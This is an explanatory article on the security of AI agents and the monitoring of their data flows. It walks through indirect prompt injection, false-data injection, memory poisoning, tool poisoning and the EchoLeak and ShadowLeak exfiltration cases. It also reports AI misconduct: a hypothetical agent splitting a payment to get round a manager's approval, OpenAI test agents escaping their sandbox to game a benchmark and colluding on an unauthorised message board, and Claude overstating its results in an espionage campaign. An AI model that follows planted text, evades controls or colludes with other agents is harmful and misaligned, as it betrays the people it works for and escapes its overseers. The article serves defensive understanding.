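# Security of AI Agents and Monitoring of Their Data Flows

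## What is an AI agent, and what data passes through it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. The tool may be a database query, a mail account, a payment system or a web browser. A company can give an agent a goal, such as paying the supplier invoices that arrive today, and leave it to work out the steps. To do that work, the agent needs access to private records and to accounts that can move money or send messages, often on other organisations' systems. The security of AI agents concerns how attackers misuse that access and how operators can prevent it. Monitoring an agent's data flows means recording and checking what the agent reads, produces and sends.

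People use the word "agent" loosely. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a security analysis of open-source agents, adopt a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

### The agent loop

Pirch and colleagues describe the loop as a short algorithm. The software around the model, which they call the agent runtime, waits for an event, such as a user's message, an incoming email or a timer. The event either supplies a goal or triggers a standing one. The runtime then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before choosing its next action. At the start of a run, the context contains the operator's standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools and anything the runtime has fetched from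 earlier sessions.

The runtime passes this context to the model, which returns text. If the text names a tool and its arguments, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result to the context. A tool call consists of this request to outside software, its arguments, and the response. The runtime then passes the whole context back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. The runtime then sends a final message to the user.

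The model only produces text. Ordinary software acts on that text, so the model never touches the database or the bank itself. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system that allows or blocks requests. The comparison is useful because it implies that the controls should be in the runtime, where an engineer can write and test them, rather than depend on the model's good judgment.

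This basic design also never removes anything from the context. A bank account number that arrives at the second step is still in the model's input at the fifth, mixed with text from every other source.

### Tools, memory and sub-agents

A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file or searches a calendar. Many agents also have skills, which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal with the available tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses the tool calls during the run, so the same skill can lead to different calls in a different context. An operator therefore cannot tell from the skill alone which data a run will touch.

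Most agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for messages between AI applications and outside software. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' July 2026 release announcement.

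The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet. For each server the host creates a client, a component that holds the connection. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The client sends the server a request named tools/list. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts.
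2. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model.
3. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, and the host adds the result to the context.

The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. Every request now carries its own version number and a description of the client's capabilities, so a server can handle it without stored information from earlier ones. A server that needs to link two calls, for example to keep a shopping basket open, returns an identifier. The model has to pass it back as an argument in later calls, so state that used to be kept in the connection now passes through the context as ordinary data.

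How much checking happens along this path depends on who builds the host and the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tool use, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may call them without a person selecting them. It requires servers to validate inputs and apply access controls. It only recommends that applications let a human refuse calls, show the arguments before they are sent, and log tool use. In May, before the specification's July revision, the NSA found that many implementations omitted authentication entirely. The July text still gives advice for servers that run without it.

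Agent memory is information the agent stores in one session and can recall in a later one. The runtime looks up relevant entries when it assembles the context, so a sentence the agent saved last month can affect a choice it makes today. Some agents also create sub-agents that each handle part of the task. The first agent sends them instructions and data and receives their results, which adds another data flow.

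### One invoice, from arrival to payment

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles 200 invoices a day using four tools: read_mail, query_suppliers, create_payment and send_mail. The supplier table has 4,000 rows, each with one supplier's name, contact address, payment terms and bank account. The agent needs exactly one of those rows to process a normal invoice.

A stationery firm emails an invoice for €480, and its arrival starts a run. The model first calls **read_mail**. The agent sends the message's identifier to the mail server and receives the sender, the text and the attached invoice, which gives a supplier number, invoice number, amount, due date and payment account.

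The model uses this to write a query containing the supplier number and sends it through **query_suppliers**. The database returns the supplier's row. The model compares the account on the invoice with the account on file, and they match.

The agent then uses **create_payment** to send the payment system the account, amount, due date and invoice number. The system creates a payment order and returns its reference. The model then writes a short confirmation and sends it with **send_mail** to the contact address in the supplier's row. This email leaves the company and contains the invoice number, amount and payment date. Finally, the model writes one line for the accounts department saying that the invoice is paid.

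Paying one bill takes four tool calls and five model calls, because the model runs once more to finish. Over a day, that adds up to 800 tool calls and 1,000 model calls. The supplier's row, which contains the bank details, enters the context after the second model call and is included in the input to the remaining three. If the company rents its model from an outside provider, the agent sends the bank details to that provider three times to pay one bill.

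Everything the agent reads, produces, sends or stores in this run is operational data, as distinct from the data on which a developer trained the model. It passes through six stages, which together make up the data lifecycle:

- **Collection:** the mail, the invoice and the supplier's row enter the context.
- **Processing:** the model extracts the amount and compares the two account numbers.
- **Use in actions:** the amount and the account become arguments of a payment order.
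- **Sharing:** the confirmation goes to the supplier, and the context goes to the model's provider if there is one.
- **Storage:** the payment record, the copy in the sent-mail folder, the log of the run and any note in the agent's memory remain after the run has ended.
- **Deletion:** the company removes those copies once it no longer needs them or no longer has the right to hold them.

The stages overlap in practice. Collection happens twice before any payment, and storage may begin with the first log entry. Deletion is difficult because, even in this small system, a single supplier's request requires deleting data from at least four places.

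### Six places where the data sits

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents published in June, sorts data by location rather than by stage in the lifecycle. It lists six "data surfaces", which are stores or channels that an agent reads and writes, each with its own access rules and its own way of leaking. For each surface, the survey names a sensitive unit, the smallest thing whose disclosure would violate someone's privacy.

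| Surface | Sensitive unit | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Rows, columns, query results, and the schema (the names and structure of the tables) | The supplier table |
| Files | Records, fields, document contents | The attached invoice |
| Document indexes | Passages, their numerical encodings, and the scores that rank them | None; a searchable archive of contracts would add one |
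| Tools | Arguments, responses and side effects of calls | The mail and payment systems |
| Agent memory | Stored facts, past results, user history | Any note kept from one invoice to the next |
| Messages between agents | The messages and any shared context | None; a sub-agent that checks tax numbers would add one |

To build a document index, software converts each passage of a collection into a list of numbers. The agent can then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of its query. Both the passages and the numbers can leak, and attackers can partly reconstruct the text from the numbers.

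A database can have access rules for each row or column, but a file usually has no such rules, so an agent that can open it can read all of it. An agent writes to its memory as it works, so data stored while serving one user can be retrieved while it serves another.

### The security terms

Security engineers sort harm to data into three kinds. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described them as unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The invoice agent would breach confidentiality if it showed one supplier's bank details to another. A changed account number in the supplier table would breach integrity and send money to the wrong place. If the agent flooded the payment system with requests until staff could no longer use it, availability would suffer. One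 kind of harm can occur without the others. For example, a thief who copies the supplier table breaches confidentiality but leaves every row correct and available.

The agent's only authority over any of this is delegated, meaning that a person or organisation has given it permission to act on their behalf. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses "principal" for the holder of permissions, which is also the unit of accountability. Delegation weakens the link between permission and accountability, because a payment made under the agent's account does not by itself identify the person whose wishes it carried out.

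The rule of least privilege, also from the 1975 paper, is that a program gets only the access its current task needs. For one invoice, the agent needs one of the table's 4,000 rows. But if every invoice came from a different supplier, it would legitimately need every row within twenty working days, so a company that sets permissions once, at installation, will tend to grant access to the whole table. Strict least privilege requires a new decision for each task, which is most of the difficulty. MCP allows for this, since a server may vary the list of tools it offers according to the authorisation that comes with the request.

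Excess authority becomes dangerous when someone else can direct its use. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf.

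The same pattern applies to agents with little change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance released in April 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The invoice agent is similarly exposed because anyone can send it an email, and the next section covers what happens when that email contains planted instructions. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Moving money hardly fits that description, but it is the kind of work companies want to give to agents.

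### Why a check on the final answer misses most of the run

With a chatbot, a user typed a question, the model wrote an answer and the exchange ended. The model opened no outside records and took no action, so anything it disclosed would appear in its answer. An operator could filter that answer before the user saw it, though the filter might work badly.

Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why an agent has no such single place. It draws on many sources at once, which expose data in different ways. It works in steps, so sensitive data passes through queries, retrieved rows and tool arguments long before the agent produces an answer. It keeps data from one session to the next. It acts with delegated authority, often more than the task requires. Finally, every protective step makes the agent less useful, because an agent that sees only a masked account number cannot pay the bill. This last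 reason differs from the others because it also applies to chatbots, and it shows only that no operator can set one level of masking that is right for all tasks.

The survey's argument is mostly analytical, but Lahjouji and Colaco also cite measurements from a benchmark of multi-agent systems, in which the internal channels raised total exposure well above what the outputs alone revealed.

The problem is worse because the final message comes after the payment order and the outgoing mail, so a filter that blocks it cannot undo either. The message also omits part of the record. In the algorithm of Pirch and colleagues, the runtime returns only the parts it can display, and what the user sees depends on the channel and on how much detail someone has configured. For the stationery firm's invoice, the accounts department sees one line from four tool calls. That line could have been exactly the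 same if the agent had also mailed the other 3,999 rows to a stranger.

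## How can data that an agent reads make it act for an attacker?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. For example, a document that the agent opens during its work can instruct it to send the attacker a supplier table. The attacker does not have to break into any account, and only needs a way to put text in front of the agent, such as writing to the address that a company publishes for its accounts department.

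### Why instructions and data mix

Conventional software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. A programmer writes the rules of a payment program in advance, and an invoice only supplies values, such as the amount. This separation can fail, as in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. An engineer can fix the program so that it treats the text only as a value.

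A language model has no obvious place to make that correction, because its context holds the operator's instructions and every tool result in one text. Developers mark where each tool result begins and ends, and they train models to disregard orders inside it. But the markers are part of the same text, and training only makes models less likely to obey such orders. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AgentDojo* that models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

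Telling the model to ignore everything in the data would not work either, because the invoice agent has to act on the contents of invoices. A genuine invoice is a request for money from an outsider. The model has to accept a request for €480 by the end of the month and refuse a request for the supplier list, and both may be in the same paragraph.

The academic literature on this question begins in February 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, usually someone trying to make a chatbot break its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write a page or send an email can also give the model instructions. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. The paper lists several routes for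 the attack, including pages that a search would return, emails, and instructions hidden in images. The harms range from data theft to a worm that spreads between mail assistants. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. These qualitative examples showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

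A compact definition comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data that a tool generates itself (such as the sender field of an email), U the untrusted data (such as the body), and A the attacker's text. The attacker can only place A inside U. An injected instruction succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

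In words, the model's output is nearly the same as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions.

### The attacked invoice

Suppose that one of the day's 200 emails to the hypothetical company carries an ordinary-looking invoice, and that the attached document also contains a planted request to send the whole supplier table to an outside address. The run could then go as follows:

1. The agent calls read_mail. The planted text enters the context along with the supplier number, the amount and the due date.
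2. The model's plan changes. In a normal run it would now look up one supplier. The context now describes two jobs, and the model picks an action that serves both.
3. The agent calls query_suppliers without a supplier number, and the database returns all 4,000 rows.
4. The agent calls send_mail with the outside address as the recipient and the rows as the message.
5. The model goes back to the invoice. It finds the right row among the 4,000, compares the account numbers, creates the payment and sends the usual confirmation.

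The run takes five tool calls instead of the normal four. The payment is correct, and the agent has permission to make each call. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The sender of the invoice has no right to see the table, but the agent does, and the database checks only the agent's permissions.

The attacker had to control the contents of one email. Nothing from the attack stays in the agent after the run unless the agent saves something to memory. But the email remains in the mailbox and could trigger the same sequence if the agent opened it again.

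### How often an injection works

These attacks work only if the model follows the planted text, and often it doesn't. Debenedetti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, built AgentDojo in 2024 to measure how often it does. The benchmark simulates an office suite with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting contains invented records, and the agent has a total of 74 tools for reading and changing them across the four settings.

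In AgentDojo, a user task is an ordinary job, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases. The office setting supplies 240 of these (40 user tasks times 6 injection tasks).

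After each run, a short program inspects the simulated records to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over having another model judge the run, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
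- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack rate means little without the other two measures, since an agent that never called a tool would have an attack rate of zero but would also pay no bills. The attacked invoice run would count as both a successful attack and a failure of utility under attack, even though the supplier got the right amount.

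In the 2024 tests, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once the testers added a separate detector. Most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models seemed more secure partly because they often tried to carry out the injected task but failed.

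Those figures are out of date, and the benchmark has grown since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task pairs in it.

Even a low success rate gives limited protection when the attacker can send more emails. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, nine invoices would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Similar emails to the same model are probably not independent, so the attacker might need more than nine. But the company receives 200 emails a day and would hardly notice nine more.

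### EchoLeak, a case in a commercial product

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of this material, and told Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak. The group's head, Ravia (2025), gives the fullest account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

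In an attack that Aim Labs designed against Microsoft's Copilot, the attacker sent an employee an email, which could come from any address. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search component retrieved the email as relevant. Aim Labs had written the email to match questions on many subjects. Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions.

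*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 that used an earlier flaw in the same product. It also began with an email and collected data from the inbox, but the user then had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Ravia calls EchoLeak "zero-click" because the victim no longer had to click a link. The term is slightly generous, since the employee still had to use Copilot, though only for its normal purpose of answering questions.

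The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, which includes the conversation so far and whatever the search had retrieved. That is less than the whole mailbox, but it might well include the most valuable documents on the subject of the question. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published the details on 11 June.

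Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for this failure, in which text from outside the organisation caused the model to use internal data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to fetch things for it. This underlying pattern is called the confused deputy. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to present them as a new category.

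Willison (2025) treats the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his rule that a system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. In Copilot, the way to send data out was a side effect of how the browser displayed an answer, and Aim Labs had to work to find it. The invoice agent has all three by design, through query_suppliers, read_mail and send_mail.

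A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

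### False facts in place of orders

The emails in both cases contained orders, and developers have worked hard on getting models to disregard orders in data. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described an attack that does without them. It plants false information in a form that looks as if the tool itself had supplied it. In their notation, the attack succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

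The model continues with the task its user gave it, but it treats the attacker's text as trusted data. One of their examples is an email whose body looks to the model like a second email from somebody else. The invoice agent could mistake one message from a stranger for two, with the second appearing to come from the finance director and confirming a supplier's new bank account. The agent would then pay the invoice as instructed, but to the wrong account.

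An ordinary program would find only one email in the same record, because it applies the format's rules exactly. The model recognizes the format by resemblance, and Choi and colleagues found that even an imperfect imitation of it could work.

They tested the attack on products that people already use:

- **Web agents.** A planted product review could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser click a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", while the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews.
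- **Coding agents running commands.** Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took a stranger's comment on a software project for one by the project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended.
- **Coding agents reviewing code.** The same three products accepted a proposed change to a project without examining the actual code. The change's description contained harmless code that the model took for the code it was supposed to fetch, so it reviewed that instead.

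Most of these products required a person to approve the action first, but the request for approval did not give that person enough reliable information to notice the problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. A seventh product, the ChatGPT Atlas browser, resisted the attack on web agents because it labelled the parts of a page with random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

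Choi and colleagues also tested the attack on six models. It worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web-page data. Against agents with recent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time, evidently because those defences look for instructions. The attacker in these tests has to control one comment, review or email and know roughly how the agent formats its data. The attack leaves nothing in the agent, but its effects, such as a purchase or accepted code, remain.

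Orders placed in the data an agent reads still work on some agents. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity showed attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants that began with text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, one invitation gave the attacker control of the whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw, but of the five makers, only Google patched everything Zenity had reported. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

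### Memory that acts in a later session

The attacks described so far have to achieve their goal in the run that reads the planted text. If the agent has a memory, an attack can also succeed in a later run. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could persist by copying itself into a model's memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on personal agents that read their users' email.

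The MemGhost attack succeeds only if the agent stores a false statement from an email in its memory, its reply does not reveal this to the user, and the statement affects what the agent does in a later session. In one test case, the false statement was that the user's daily limit for the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000 (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026).

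For each test, Zhang and colleagues delivered harmless emails and one malicious email through a working mail server. After the agent had processed the emails, the researchers opened a new session and asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. They wrote the malicious emails with MemGhost, a language model they had trained on a simulated agent. MemGhost had one attempt per case and got no feedback from the target. The table gives the share of 56 test cases in which all three conditions held. "Background" means that the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and "foreground" means that a user asked it to and saw the reply.

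| Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

MiniMax-M2.5's foreground figure is low because the model tended to include its working notes in its replies, which exposed the attack. It still saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks may be harder to notice in models with tidier output.

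Several features of the test raise the rates. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted by hand, changed the behaviour of an agent running GPT-5.4. The 56 test cases come from those 108, so each uses a falsehood already known to work on one of the models. The test also begins with the email in the inbox, as The Hacker News points out, so spam filters cannot block it. Finally, a language model judged the outcomes, a method AgentDojo's designers deliberately avoided.

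The two tests measure different attacks on different goals, so the rise from under 25% in AgentDojo to 87.5% here doesn't show a trend. The simpler attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison are better evidence of how models have changed. Five handwritten injections, including a plain request to save the statement silently, never achieved the full attack on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The plain request still worked on Grok 4.1 Fast in 78.6% of background cases. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore resisted crude attempts, but an attacker who could train a model to write the emails still succeeded.

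The attack fully succeeded far less often when the user took the simple precaution of asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. Against GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenClaw, the rate of full success fell to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and although the user now had a chance to notice the entry, someone still had to remove it.

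The attacker must control one email and know or guess that an agent reads the victim's mail. The saved statement remains even after the email is deleted. The effect is strongest when the agent writes the statement to a file that the runtime loads at the start of every session. For example, a single email in March could cause the invoice agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. In April, an email arrives containing only an invoice with the new account number. The model detects that the number does not match the supplier table, finds the note in its context and pays.

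### Tool descriptions and third-party components

The model uses the tool descriptions supplied by each server to decide when to call a tool and with which arguments. Whoever writes a description can therefore put text into every run in which the tool is available, even if the run never uses it. Misusing this ability is called tool poisoning. The attacker has to control the server or the text it publishes, which is harder than sending an email. But the text stays in place for as long as the company keeps the connection, and it appears in a part of the context that normally holds guidance for the model.

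Suppose the company adds a tool that checks suppliers' tax numbers and is described as needing each supplier's complete record. The agent would then send the supplier's bank account details with every check. The tool's operator would gradually collect the record of every supplier that sent an invoice, even though the agent never ran a large query or wrote to an unfamiliar address.

Reading a tool's description before approving it helps only until the description changes. In *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services, for about six weeks in May and June 2026 and found that 931 changed. Their suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and altered the inputs of 664 tools. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. By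 the end of June, 283 connectors were placing general instructions in the model's context in addition to the descriptions of individual tools. Through one of these connectors, the software company Aleph told agents to send a feedback report whenever a tool gave a poor result. These reports could include the data the user was working on.

PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors these changes, does not report that any of them was malicious, and most were probably routine product development. But an attacker who took over a connector could make the same kinds of change, and PromptArmor found that suppliers rarely notify users or ask for their consent again.

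A malicious tool can do harm without misleading the model. If an attacker wrote the code behind send_mail, that code could copy every message to another address or return false results, even when the model called the tool correctly. The attacker has to get the company to install the component, or take over one it already uses, and the component keeps working until someone removes it. The procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance fails in this way, through a tool that everyone had considered low-risk. Skills combine both problems, because a skill is text that the model is supposed to follow, and it may direct the model to any tool the agent has.

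Other software on the same machine can make an agent act for an attacker. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported that a browser extension could pose as the user and start any of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including reading Gmail and Google Docs. The Hacker News (2026) limits this to extensions that can run scripts on the claude.ai website, which is more precise than the statement in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) that any extension a user installs could do it. By default the user still has to approve the task. TechRadar gives the severity as 7.7 out of 10 with that setting and 9.6 if the user has switched approval off. The flaw was still present on 7 July in version 1.0.80, then the current release.

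An attacker can also tamper with the model. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей*, 2026), Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples could lead a model to write insecure code on new tasks while appearing to work normally. This would affect every agent that runs on the model, whatever data the agent reads.

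Constantin presents the work of Manifold, Zhang and colleagues, Paxton-Fear and PromptArmor as four teams breaking agents through the same flaw within about ten days. The grouping is a useful warning about how much access people give to agents, but the flaws differ, and PromptArmor broke nothing; it measured how connectors change. The extension flaw is a conventional programming error that Claude for Chrome could fix by rejecting simulated clicks, which browsers already mark as untrusted. The sentence planted in an invoice has no comparable fix inside the model, because no label on that sentence can force the model to ignore it.

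## What harm have agents done to the systems they can reach?

An agent can do damage without anyone planting instructions in its data. In 2025 a group of spies directed an agent to break into other organisations' systems. In 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into outside systems while working on tasks that did not require it. Defenders need to know the cause of an incident, because a control that works against one cause may do nothing against another.

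### Misuse, overreach and excess access

Misuse means deliberately using an agent to attack. A person chooses the target, and the agent does much of the work, such as searching for weaknesses and sorting stolen files. Restricting the agent's permissions helps little if the attacker runs the agent and picks its tools. The attack then fails only if the model refuses, the model's provider notices or the victim's defences stop it. Insiders can misuse agents too. A clerk at the hypothetical invoice company could tell the agent to pay a supplier that doesn't exist.

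An agent overreaches when it takes an unauthorised step to finish a legitimate task. Usually something has blocked it, such as a missing file or a refused request, and its next action may be a way around the obstacle. Suppose the payment system rejects a €12,000 invoice because payments above €10,000 need a manager's approval. The agent creates two payments of €6,000 instead and reports success, so the supplier is paid without a manager seeing the invoice.

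An agent has excess access when its permissions break the rule of least privilege. This can go on for years without harm, until something else goes wrong. If the invoice agent leaves the supplier number out of a query and pastes the result into a confirmation, it could disclose the bank details of one supplier or of 4,000, depending on how much of the table it can read.

The causes often occur together, but they differ in who is responsible. Misuse involves a culprit who acted intentionally. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, however, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse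 Act and compared the case to the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

### An espionage campaign carried out with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

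The group's software broke each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude, which used mostly open-source security tools through MCP servers. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators misled the model about who they were. An attack went roughly as follows:

1. A person entered a target, and Claude surveyed its systems.
2. Claude looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code.
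3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network and tried them on further systems.
5. Claude extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, and a person approved what to take.
6. Claude documented each stage, so that another operator could carry on.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for someone typing. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is about 3 to 5%, lower than the 10 to 20% implied by Anthropic's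 estimate, presumably because the examples leave out choosing targets and building the software.

Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Claude took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. In the database example, it also altered the system by creating a hidden user account for later access. There is some evidence that the group handed its access to other teams, so the harm may have continued after Claude's part ended.

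The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Its staff then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed. It also doesn't say whether any victim had detected the attack independently.

The report identifies no alert that staff ignored. Anthropic had a more general warning earlier, when it found criminals using Claude in intrusions in June 2025, with people directing each step. The September attack was harder to recognise from individual requests because each one resembled routine security work.

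Claude often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Almost all of this relies on Anthropic's own account. The company could see only the use of its own model, and its report includes no technical indicators that would let outsiders check the attribution to China. The campaign was evidently not isolated, though. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, tags Anthropic's later report *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) with 37 group labels, but this is not a count of groups that broke into systems.

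### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not know at the time whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI runs the test in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off, to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to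 work with other agents.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past the controls that isolated them from the internet.

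The best evidence of the agents' aims comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text a model generates before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Agents described the attack in their chains of thought as outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help their "peers".

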